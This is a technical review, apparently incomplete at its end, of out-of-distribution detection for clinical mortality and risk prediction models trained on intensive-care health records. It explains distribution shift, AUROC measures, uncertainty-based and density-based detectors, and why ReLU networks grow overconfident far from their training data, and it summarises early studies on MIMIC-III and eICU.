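# Out-of-distribution detection for clinical prediction models on health records: the state of the evidence

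## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

A clinical prediction model uses the data in a patient's record to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as death in hospital. It learns the link between record and outcome from past patients, so any evidence that it works is about people like them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means trying to recognize when an individual new patient is unlike those past patients, before anyone acts on the prediction.

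Suppose a hospital trained a mortality model on its intensive care patients up to the end of 2019, and its first COVID-19 patient arrives in the spring of 2020. The model takes inputs such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pH, and outputs a risk of, say, 12%, in the same format as for any other patient. The doctor cannot tell from the number that the training data contained no one with this disease. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) start from this situation in *Trust Issues* and argue that a model should be less certain about such a patient, so that doctors and nurses do not take the prediction at face value.

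The pandemic disrupted real models. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used cases treated at a German university hospital between 2014 and 2019 to train 269 models to predict death after surgery. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the models on average gave the higher risk to the one who died 92% of the time for patients from January to March 2020, and 87% of the time for patients from April and May, during the first pandemic wave. That spring, the University of Michigan paused a sepsis model's alerts after nurses complained of too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021).

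However, a model can sometimes predict well for patients unlike those it was trained on. In *Predicting lethal courses in critically ill COVID-19 patients*, a model trained on 718 patients with other viral pneumonias ranked COVID-19 patients by risk of death correctly 86% of the time, better than the standard severity scores. A flag is therefore a reason for caution, but the prediction for a flagged patient may still be right.

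### Distribution shift

Write x for a patient's features and y for the outcome. The training patients come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor describes which patients turn up, and the second describes how their features relate to the outcome. A new patient is in-distribution if they come from the same distribution and OOD if they come from some other distribution q. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

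Either factor can change without the other. When hospitals postponed elective operations in 2020, the mix of patients on the wards changed, which is a change in p(x). If a new drug then saves patients who would earlier have died with the same vital signs, p(y | x) has changed, even though the patients may look the same as before. Kagerbauer and colleagues call this second kind of change concept drift and think that both kinds affected their models. They have direct evidence for the first kind, since the distributions of many input variables differed significantly between the two periods. Their evidence for concept drift is weaker. The best models during the first wave mostly relied on different variables from the best models before it, but this could also happen by chance when one selects the best of hundreds of candidates. The death rate stayed at about 1% throughout, so a change in how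 often patients died does not explain the decline in the models' performance.

Researchers define covariate shift differently. Ulmer and colleagues apply the term to any case in which p(x) and q(x) differ. They note that other authors, among them Shimodaira and Moreno-Torres, also require p(y | x) to stay fixed. Under the stricter definition, a model that had learned p(y | x) perfectly would remain correct for every new patient, so the only danger is in regions where a model had too few patients to learn from. The looser definition also covers cases where p(y | x) changes, as it would if COVID-19 patients died more often than earlier patients with the same vital signs.

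Any detector therefore has two limits. First, the outcome is not yet known at the time of prediction, so the detector has only x and cannot detect a change in p(y | x) alone. Second, OOD strictly refers to where a patient comes from. If the training data contain no men, a man who arrives later is OOD by definition, but his heart rate, age and laboratory values may match those of a woman in the training set. In that case, a detector cannot identify him as OOD unless sex is among the features. How well detection can work therefore depends on how much the two groups overlap.

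### Novelty scores and how to grade them

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) defines a detector as a function f, which gives each patient x a novelty score f(x), and a threshold λ. If f(x) ≥ λ, the detector flags the patient as out-of-distribution (OOD). Otherwise, it allows the prediction to be used.

Detectors differ in where the score comes from. An uncertainty-based detector uses the prediction model's uncertainty about the patient. A density-based detector is a separate model of the training patients, and its score is high for patients to whom it assigns low probability or whom it reconstructs poorly. A post-hoc detector computes a score from the outputs or internal activations of an already trained classifier. It is called distance-based if the score measures how far the patient is from the training patients in the classifier's internal representation.

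To evaluate a detector, researchers need patients known to be in-distribution or OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train the detector on in-distribution patients, then use it to score other in-distribution patients and a group of OOD patients. They label the in-distribution patients 0 and the OOD patients 1, and measure how well the score separates the two groups. The invented example below has six in-distribution and four OOD patients, sorted by score.

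| Rank | Novelty score | Patient | In-distribution patients with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | OOD | 6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | in-distribution | |
| 3 | 6.8 | OOD | 5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | OOD | 5 |
| 5 | 4.9 | in-distribution | |
| 6 | 4.1 | in-distribution | |
| 7 | 3.7 | OOD | 3 |
| 8 | 2.2 | in-distribution | |
| 9 | 1.5 | in-distribution | |
| 10 | 0.8 | in-distribution | |

Detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD patient scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution patient. The 4 OOD and 6 in-distribution patients in the table form 24 pairs. The OOD patient scores higher in 6 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that OOD patients tend to score lower than in-distribution ones.

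Detection AUROC needs no threshold, which makes comparisons convenient, but it doesn't show what would happen on a ward. The false positive rate at 95% sensitivity comes closer to showing this. To calculate it, one lowers the threshold until the detector catches at least 95% of the OOD patients, then measures the share of in-distribution patients it also flags. With only four OOD patients, the detector must catch all four, so the threshold must drop to 3.7. Three of the six in-distribution patients then score above the threshold, so the false positive rate is 50%.

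Neither number depends on how common OOD patients are, and in a hospital they may be rare. If 10 in 1,000 patients are OOD and the detector performs as in the table, it flags those 10 and 495 others, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 2%. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for such settings.

AUROC is also used to measure performance on the clinical task. Prediction AUROC is the chance that a patient who dies receives a higher predicted risk than one who survives. The COVID-19 percentages above were prediction AUROCs. Ulmer and colleagues compute both measures for the same networks, using the predicted risk as the score for prediction and the uncertainty about that prediction as the score for detection. A network can do well at prediction and no better than chance at detection, so an AUROC of 0.85 is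 hard to interpret without knowing which task it refers to.

### What a health record gives a model

An electronic health record (EHR) holds a patient's measurements, diagnoses, drugs and care events, and these data accumulate fastest in intensive care. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely used database with a mean of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission. These data arrive at irregular times, but most of the prediction models in this field take a row of fixed length as input.

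A common solution is to summarize each time series as a fixed set of features. Ulmer and colleagues take 14 variables, such as heart rate, glucose and the Glasgow coma scale, from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. For each variable, they use seven windows (the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%) and compute six statistics per window: minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and the number of measurements. This gives 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues use the same windows and statistics. Summarizing loses much of the course of an illness. The features also reflect staff behavior, because the number of measurements depends on how often staff take them. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that routine clinical data reflect the processes that generated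 them. A detector could therefore respond to a ward's charting habits as readily as to an unusual illness.

Gaps in the record carry the same kind of information, since a doctor who sees no sign of infection may not order a test for it. Kagerbauer and colleagues added a yes-or-no variable to show whether each sometimes-missing value was present. Ulmer and colleagues filled gaps with the average, which probably makes patients with few measurements look more typical than they are. Azizmalayeri and colleagues excluded patients who were missing any of the values their models used, so they did not test their detectors on incomplete records.

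Records also mix numbers with categories. Zadorozhny and colleagues worked mainly with 49 continuous and 7 categorical features, and they warn that many density models suit only continuous data, because a category such as the type of admission has no natural order or distance. Rare outcomes cause a different problem. In their data, 4.9% of patients died or returned to intensive care within a week of discharge. A density model trained on few such patients may flag the next one as OOD, even though the prediction model is meant to identify these patients.

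### The databases

Most of the experiments use a few intensive care databases. MIMIC-III covers one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, from 2001 to 2012. It includes 38,597 adult patients, and 11.5% of their hospital admissions ended in death. It also contains newborns.

MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital and starts in 2008, so the two overlap in time. The current version, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe in *MIMIC-IV*, runs to 2022 and holds 94,458 intensive care stays. The curators added the pandemic years only in July 2024, so experiments on earlier versions could not include COVID-19 patients. To protect privacy, the curators shift each patient's dates by a random amount and disclose only a three-year period, such as 2017–2019, which limits how precisely researchers can study change over time.

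*The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a multi-hospital counterpart to MIMIC, covering 200,859 stays of 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data did not contribute to eICU, so the two sources are independent. Coverage varies by hospital. For example, only 152 of the 208 have any data on drug infusions.

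The first release of AmsterdamUMCdb, a database from a Dutch university hospital, covered 23,106 admissions of 20,109 patients between 2003 and 2016. DANS's *How to reuse data* (2026) lists a larger release of 78,000 admissions up to 2023. Zadorozhny and colleagues used data from the same hospital, with one row for each day a patient spent in intensive care.

Study cohorts are smaller than the databases they come from. Ulmer and colleagues included only adults who stayed at least 48 hours and had usable data, which left 21,139 of the 61,532 stays in MIMIC-III. In their experiments, "in-distribution" means similar to these patients, a group that excludes anyone who left intensive care after a day.

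### Where the OOD patients come from

No database labels its patients as OOD, so researchers have to create OOD examples. The crudest way is to corrupt values. Ulmer and colleagues pick one feature at random, multiply it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set, and repeat this with a hundred different features. This imitates a unit error or a broken device. Results on such data reveal little about performance on real patients, who tend to differ in many features at once and by modest amounts. Ulmer and colleagues themselves argue that artificial data of this kind cannot be the only test.

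A second way is to remove a group of patients from training and bring it back at test time. With advice from clinicians, Ulmer and colleagues did this for newborns, for groups defined by sex and ethnicity, for emergency and elective admissions, and for several diagnoses, including epilepsy and thyroid disorders. They also tested each feature for a difference between the group and the remaining training patients, and reported the percentage of features that differed. This check helps readers interpret a low detection AUROC, which means something different for a group that hardly differs from the rest than for one that plainly does. The method requires training a new detector for each withheld group.

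Zadorozhny and colleagues prefer, where possible, to use patients whom the study would have excluded as OOD examples. Every clinical model has inclusion criteria, and patients who fail them are OOD by design. Some criteria are static, such as age, while others are dynamic, so a patient's status can change during a stay. The Amsterdam model predicts what happens after discharge and is trained on each patient's last day in intensive care, so a patient five days from discharge is OOD but becomes in-distribution on the last day. They also treat ventilated patients as OOD, although no feature records ventilation directly and the detector has to infer it from other values. Their dataset also included a real new disease, COVID-19, with 130 confirmed and 140 suspected patients.

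The remaining source of OOD patients is another hospital. Researchers train on MIMIC and treat eICU patients as OOD, then swap the two, using only variables found in both databases. This tests whether the detector can flag patients from elsewhere, but a good result may reflect differences in equipment and record-keeping as much as differences between the patients.

Near-OOD patients closely resemble the training patients, while far-OOD patients differ plainly from them. The terms come from image research, where a far-OOD test might show pictures of clothing, a class the network has never seen, to a network trained on handwritten digits. A mortality model never meets a new class, because every patient either dies or survives. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore classify data by origin, treating a group split off from the same database as near-OOD and a different database as far-OOD. They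 treat corrupted values as moving from near-OOD to far-OOD as the multiplier grows.

The convention is useful but imprecise. Newborns in MIMIC-III would count as near-OOD under it, even though they differed from the training patients in a larger share of features than any other group Ulmer and colleagues withheld from that database. Zadorozhny and colleagues describe all their groups as near-OOD, from patients a few days from discharge to patients with a previously unknown disease. Two studies' results for near-OOD patients may therefore come from detection tasks of very different difficulty.

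## How uncertainty scores work and why theory expects them to fail

An uncertainty-based detector relies on the prediction model being less certain about unfamiliar patients, so it does not need a second model of the patient data. Whether it works depends on which kind of uncertainty the score measures and how the score behaves far from the training data.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

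Suppose a mortality model gives two patients a risk of 50%. The first resembles a thousand training patients, half of whom died. The second resembles no one in the training data. The uncertainty about the first patient is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcome, and adding another thousand similar patients would leave the estimate at 50%. The uncertainty about the second is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data and would shrink if the model had records of similar patients.

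In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) describe aleatoric uncertainty as overlap between classes, which only new or better features can reduce. They divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about a model's parameters and uncertainty about its structure, and note that machine learning research often considers only the parameters.

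OOD detection needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The predicted risk mainly expresses aleatoric uncertainty, and one cannot tell from a predicted risk of 50% alone which of the two patients it belongs to.

### Four scores

Most uncertainty scores start from K predictions for the same patient. Write p₁, …, p_K for the K predicted risks of death and p̄ for their average. The entropy of a risk p, in bits, is

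H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The four common scores are then:

- Maximum class probability: max(p̄, 1 − p̄), which becomes an uncertainty score when subtracted from 1
- Predictive entropy: H(p̄)
- Standard deviation across models: √[(1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²]
- Mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The first two scores also work with a single model (K = 1). Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the predicted risk is 50%, and falls to 0 as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. High entropy therefore means high uncertainty. The appendix to Ulmer and colleagues' study states the reverse, although its formula for entropy is the standard one. Its formula for the standard deviation omits the square and the square root, so it would give zero for every patient.

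Mutual information is the total uncertainty, H(p̄), minus the average uncertainty of the individual models. The difference measures how much the models disagree and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For example, an ensemble of five models that predict risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has the same total uncertainty as one in which all five predict 0.5, but only the first has mutual information above zero.

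| Score | Risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Five risks of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum class probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.26 bits | 0 bits |

In the first ensemble, the individual entropies are 0.47, 0.88, 1, 0.88 and 0.47 bits. Their average is 0.74, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits. The first two scores are the same for both ensembles because they depend only on the average predicted probability.

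With two possible outcomes, those two scores also rank patients identically, since both depend only on how far p̄ lies from 50%, so they must have the same detection AUROC. Because most intensive care patients survive, higher entropy usually means a higher risk of death. A patient of a familiar type with a 40% risk has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while one with a 5% risk has 0.29. An alarm based on either score will therefore tend to go off for very sick patients, whether or not they are unusual. Meijerink and colleagues describe a related problem in simulated data, where, if one outcome is rare, rejecting the predictions with the highest entropy removes a large share of the patients who have that outcome.

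The standard deviation and mutual information avoid this problem only if the models agree about familiar patients and disagree about unfamiliar ones.

### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

In principle, the prediction for a patient x should average over every set of model weights θ that the training data D leave plausible:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so researchers approximate it with a limited number of predictions from different weights.

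A deep ensemble combines the predictions of several networks trained for the same task. Meijerink and colleagues trained five networks on the same patients, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. The networks ended up with different weights because each started from its own random weights and received the patients in its own random order. To score a new patient, the researchers averaged the five predicted risks and calculated the entropy of the average.

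Some variants make the members differ more. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each member learns from its own random sample of the training patients. In an anchored ensemble, each member has its own random set of anchor weights, and training penalizes its weights for moving away from them.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which reduces overfitting. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on during prediction. Meijerink and colleagues made 100 passes through the network for each patient, with a dropout rate of 0.5, so each pass switched off about half the units in a layer. The 100 predictions differ because each pass uses a different part of the network.

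A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight's single value with a probability distribution. In the Bayes by Backprop method, training adjusts the mean and spread of each distribution, balancing fit to the data against closeness to a prior distribution chosen in advance. To make a prediction, one draws a value for every weight, runs the network, and repeats with new draws.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) cites work by Wilson and Izmailov suggesting that approximations such as dropout tend to explore variations of a single solution, while ensemble members often reach several distinct ones.

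### Why confidence can grow with distance

The basic problem already appears in logistic regression. Let x be a single scaled feature, measured in standard deviations from the average, with weight 0.5 and no intercept. The predicted risk is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5x))

For a patient with x = 2, the log-odds are 1, the risk is 73% and the entropy is about 0.84 bits. If someone adds a zero by mistake, x becomes 20, the log-odds rise to 10, the risk rises to 99.995% and the entropy falls below 0.001 bits. An entropy-based detector then scores the record as far more familiar than before the error, although no training patient had a value anywhere near 20.

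A neural network can fit curved relationships, so it might seem able to avoid this. However, most of the networks in this field use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible patients into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region it is simply a linear model:

f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) contains one unnormalized score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

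As all of a patient's features are multiplied by a growing number α, the input moves along a straight line through the regions. Each region is convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, the gap between two logits generally grows in proportion to α, and the network behaves like the logistic model above.

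Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) formalized this reasoning as a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every starting point x, the probability of one class tends to 1 as α grows. The condition is mild because identical rows would mean that two classes responded identically to every feature.

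The theorem also applies only when features have no upper limit. Pixel values are capped, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. A mistyped laboratory value can be arbitrarily large unless the software rejects or clips it, so health records may be more exposed to this problem than images.

Adjusting the network's output after training does not help. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant, but logits that grow without limit still do so after the division. With two classes and a single network, it also leaves the ranking of patients by entropy unchanged, so the detection AUROC stays the same.

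Hein and colleagues also show that some classifiers avoid this problem. A radial basis function network bases its logits on how close a patient is to the training points. When a patient is far from all of them, every logit approaches zero and every class becomes equally likely, so entropy rises to its maximum. Gaussian-process output layers are meant to give neural networks a similar sensitivity to distance.

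It would be unusual for a data error to multiply every feature at once, so Ulmer and Cinà consider a single feature that grows while the others stay the same. They assume that every feature affects every logit in the region where the path ends (V has no zero entries there). Then the predicted probabilities stop changing as the feature grows. If the feature also has a different weight for each class, the probability of one class tends to 1.

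The assumption fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing feature, because increasing that feature does not change the prediction. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to be rare. In one of their simulated examples, about 6% of the plotted points lay in a region where V had a zero entry.

Their result also does not cover categorical inputs, such as the type of admission, because these cannot grow without bound. It does not cover transformers either, because their attention mechanism multiplies functions of the input together and so does not produce linear regions. In a simulated example by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, two conventional networks became more confident as inputs moved further from the data, whereas a transformer became more confident in some directions and less confident in others.

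### Why averaging does not remove the problem

The same argument applies to each member of an ensemble, although each has its own regions. As a feature becomes more extreme, every member's prediction approaches a fixed value, and so does their average. Ulmer and Cinà prove that all four scores also approach fixed values if the assumption about V holds for every member. The proof also covers Monte Carlo dropout and other methods that combine the predictions of several ReLU networks.

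Suppose that each of five members settles at a risk of either 0% or 100%. If all five settle at 100%, the entropy, standard deviation and mutual information are zero, and the ensemble is as confident as a single network. This is likely whenever the training data contain a clear trend. For example, if patients with faster heart rates died more often, all five members will probably extend that trend to impossibly fast heart rates.

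If four members settle at 100% and one at 0%, the average risk is 80% and the entropy is 0.72 bits. Mutual information is also 0.72 bits because each member is certain on its own, so the ensemble may well flag the patient. The theorem shows that the scores stop changing with distance, but not that they end up low. Ulmer and Cinà accept that diverse ensembles can sometimes succeed, and in their simulated example the anchored ensemble lacked the large areas of constant uncertainty that an ordinary ensemble had. They object that nothing guarantees the members will disagree in this way.

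Ulmer and colleagues explain the same point geometrically. A classifier is uncertain near its decision boundary. Averaging several slightly different boundaries widens the uncertain band but leaves large areas on either side where the classifier is confident. In their experiments on intensive care records, most uncertainty scores became worse at detecting corrupted records as the errors grew, which fits this account.

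Uncertainty scores can also fail at any distance from the training data, because a classifier learns only what separates its classes. *Position*, a paper arguing that supervised classifiers answer the wrong question for OOD detection, gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that confidently misclassifies an airplane. Similarly, training does not teach a mortality model to respond to an unusual combination of values if that combination did not help predict death among the training patients. Every member of an ensemble may fail to respond to it, and their agreement then does not indicate how unusual the patient is.

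### Density-based and distance-based detectors

The obvious alternative is a density-based detector, which estimates p(x) without using the outcome at all.

Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) assumes that a small number of hidden factors z generate a patient's features:

x = Wz + μ + noise

Ulmer and colleagues used 15 factors for their 588 features. If the factors and the noise are normally distributed, then x is too, with mean μ and a covariance matrix C that depends on W and the noise. The novelty score is the negative log-probability, which apart from a constant equals

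½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

This score keeps rising with distance. For a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, it is 2 for a value of 2 and 200 for a value of 20. The typing error that made the logistic model almost certain therefore raises this detector's score a hundredfold.

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The first compresses a patient's features into a few numbers, and the second reconstructs the features from those numbers. The novelty score is the reconstruction error. Training minimizes this error on the training patients, so researchers expect larger errors for unfamiliar ones. A variational autoencoder works the same way, except that it compresses each patient's features into a probability distribution over the few numbers. Meijerink and colleagues also used reconstruction error as the score for their variational autoencoder.

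A normalizing flow calculates a density directly. It learns an invertible function f that turns the complicated distribution of patients into a simple one, usually a standard normal distribution. The log-density of a patient is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how typical the transformed patient is, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. If heart rates were normally distributed with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 15, f could be (x − 85)/15. A heart rate of 130 would become 3, and its density would be about 90 times lower than that of a heart rate of 85. Real flows apply many such transformations in sequence, with neural networks computing the shifts and scales.

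Distance-based detectors return to the classifier but bypass its final probabilities. The best-known one uses the Mahalanobis distance. Let h(x) be the activations of a hidden layer for patient x. One calculates the average activations μ_c for each outcome c among the training patients, and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The squared distance is

d²(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

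The covariance matrix makes the Mahalanobis distance sensitive to unusual combinations of activations. For example, if two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 4 and 80. The second is larger because the two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

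This detector largely avoids the saturation problem, because hidden activations can keep growing after the probabilities have settled near 0 or 1. The objection about what a classifier learns still applies, because if the hidden layer doesn't encode the feature that makes a patient unusual, the distance won't reflect it.

### Objections to density models

Density models have theoretical problems of their own, which were first found in work on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. The flow assigned the house numbers a higher density than the kind of photographs it had been trained on. The same error occurred with two other types of density model, and averaging five flows did not correct it.

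Their explanation is that the house numbers lie inside the distribution of the photographs, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. For example, suppose a single feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training patients, and with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 in the OOD patients. The OOD patients cluster where the training density is highest, so even a perfect estimate of p(x) gives them lower novelty scores on average than the training patients. The detection AUROC is about 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This could happen at a hospital if a new group of stable patients had measurements that all stayed near the average.

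One response is to treat unusually high density as a warning sign too. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes checking whether an input's density is typical of the training examples. For example, if 588 features were independent and standard normal, a patient's squared distance from the mean would average 588, with a standard deviation of about 34. A patient who was exactly average on every feature would have the highest possible density but would be unlike any real patient. Clinical features are strongly correlated, which weakens this effect. In tests, the method's success on the same pair of image datasets varied drastically with the type of density model.

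Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute this explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue that the models fail because they estimate the density badly, and that even a very small estimation error can cause a failure. This is persuasive for the house numbers, which hardly ever occur in a collection of animal and vehicle photographs and should therefore have almost no density under a correct model. It is less reassuring for health records, where a new group of patients may share most of its possible values with the training patients. Even the correct density can then rank the two groups in the wrong order, as the example with one feature shows.

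Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which OOD data matter. Intuitively, for any detector, a new group could consist entirely of patients it classifies as normal.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the failure to what flows learn from images, which is mostly that neighboring pixels have similar colors. This is true of almost any picture. The training objective does not prevent the failure. For any bounded density model and any finite set of OOD points, the paper constructs another model that gives the training examples the same density but gives the OOD points an arbitrarily high one. Both models fit the training data equally well, so which one training produces depends on the design of the flow.

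The argument about pixels does not apply to health records, which have no neighboring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested flows on two tables of physics measurements, with 15 and 50 features, training on one class and treating the other as OOD. Detection AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, compared with 0.06 for a flow trained on the animal and vehicle photographs and tested on house numbers. Flows therefore seem to detect OOD data better in tables than in raw images, although they still gave many OOD examples densities typical of the training class.

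A simpler reason for caution about density models is that they use the same kind of neural network as the classifiers that fail on unfamiliar data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) raises this concern and recommends also accounting for uncertainty about the density model's parameters.

### Whether real patients lie where the scores fail

The theorems about ReLU networks describe what happens as features grow without limit. They do not establish how far a patient must be from the training data before the scores become misleading, and living patients have bounded heart rates and blood pressures. A typing error can produce a value 20 standard deviations from the average, but a new disease is more likely to shift many features by one or two standard deviations.

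The effect of many small shifts depends on their direction. Suppose a model uses 588 features, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and every feature shifts by one standard deviation. If all the shifts push the risk the same way, the log-odds change by 29 and the model becomes almost certain. If the directions are random, the typical change is only about 1.2, and the model may become more or less certain. Which case is closer to that of a real group of patients cannot be determined from theory.

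The theorems describe regions far from the training data, but uncertainty scores can also fail on patients who overlap with the training patients. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted their eICU patients in two dimensions, those with elective admissions were scattered among the others, even though many of their features differed significantly on average. This overlap makes them difficult to detect with density-based and distance-based detectors as well.

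## Early studies of model uncertainty on health records

Meijerink and colleagues set two requirements for an uncertainty score: a model's predictions should be better for patients with lower scores, and scores should be higher for OOD patients. Research on clinical data began with three studies from 2019 and 2020. All three examined how uncertainty or disagreement varies among patients, but only one tested whether it rises for kinds of patients missing from the training data.

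### A Bayesian network for intensive care

In *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) used Bayes by Backprop to train a network that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III records. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units and took 25 features, such as blood pressure, potassium and age. They measured its uncertainty about a patient as the variance of the predicted risks over repeated draws of the weights.

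They first show mathematically how this variance limits the prediction error. If predicted risks between 0 and 1 have variance v, their average p̄ must satisfy p̄(1 − p̄) ≥ v. The loss, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, therefore lies between two bounds:

−log(½ + ½√(1 − 4v)) ≤ loss ≤ −log(½ − ½√(1 − 4v))

For example, a standard deviation of 0.3 gives v = 0.09, so the average risk must lie between 10% and 90% and the loss between 0.11 and 2.30. A patient with such a high variance cannot receive an extremely confident wrong prediction. At v = 0, the loss can take any value from zero to infinity, so low uncertainty does not guarantee an accurate prediction. The bound therefore protects unusual patients only if the network gives them a high variance. Ruhe and colleagues acknowledge that it may not do so if training approximates the distribution of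 the weights badly.

On familiar patients, the most uncertain fifth of the test data contributed about 20 times as much loss as the most certain fifth. Some of this gap is expected because most patients survive, and the variance is necessarily small when the average risk is close to zero. The most certain predictions are therefore mostly correct predictions of survival.

For the OOD test, Ruhe and colleagues left 7,821 newborns out of training. They replaced features that obviously identify newborns, such as age and weight, with the training average, so that the network had to rely on the remaining features. Its uncertainty was still about 230% higher on average for the newborns. They also withheld African American patients, without reporting how many, and found an average increase of 130%.

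A higher average does not show how well the score separates individuals. In an appendix, Ruhe and colleagues report a detection AUROC of 0.76 for the Bayesian network and 0.50 for the output of an ordinary network, but they do not name the OOD group. An AUROC of 0.76 is well above chance, but the comparison changes both the network and the score. They did not report the Bayesian network's entropy or the disagreement among several ordinary networks, so the source of the improvement is unclear.

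There are other reasons not to generalize from this result. Newborns differ from adults in many measurements, so they are relatively easy to detect. Ruhe and colleagues also removed feature values more than eight interquartile ranges out, and in theory uncertainty scores are most likely to fail on such extreme values. The method may also not suit larger sets of features. When Ulmer and colleagues applied Bayes by Backprop to 588 features, its prediction AUROC on MIMIC-III was only 0.63, compared with about 0.85 for an ordinary network.

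### Two hundred networks that differ only in random seed

Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, asked how much a patient's predicted risk depends on randomness in training. They used recurrent networks, which process a record in time order, and grouped each patient's drugs, laboratory results and clinical notes into one-day blocks. After choosing the best settings, they trained 200 copies of the model on MIMIC-III, changing only the random seed.

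The 200 networks performed almost identically at predicting death in hospital, with a mean AUROC of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003, and their predicted risks were well calibrated overall. Yet the highest and lowest risks they predicted for a single patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. A typical ensemble of five would show a smaller range for the same patient, because this figure compares the two most extreme of 200 predictions.

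To see whether such differences affect decisions, Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own alarm threshold, set to catch 70% of the patients who died. They show results for two patients. The networks' predictions were similar for one but varied widely for the other, so whether that patient triggered an alarm depended on the seed. They do not report how many patients had alarms that depended on the seed.

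Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, repeatedly trained networks on Stanford outpatient records to predict unplanned hospital admissions. They compared the resulting rankings of patients with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. τ averaged 0.93 for emergency admissions and 0.59 for diabetes admissions, which were much rarer. Averaging ten networks at a time raised τ to 0.98 for emergency admissions, but Dusenberry and colleagues warn that the average alone hides disagreement between the networks, which a doctor would need to know about.

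Training 200 networks takes a lot of computation, so Dusenberry and colleagues also tested five Bayesian networks, each with probability distributions on a different set of weights. The embeddings in the table are the lists of numbers the network uses to represent each drug, test or word.

| Weights with a distribution | Prediction AUROC, MIMIC-III | Prediction AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of 200 ordinary networks) | 0.864 | 0.787 |
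| Embeddings | 0.861 | 0.773 |
| Output layer | 0.857 | 0.758 |
| Hidden and output layers | 0.861 | 0.782 |
| Recurrent, hidden and output layers | 0.854 | 0.781 |
| All weights | 0.855 | 0.782 |

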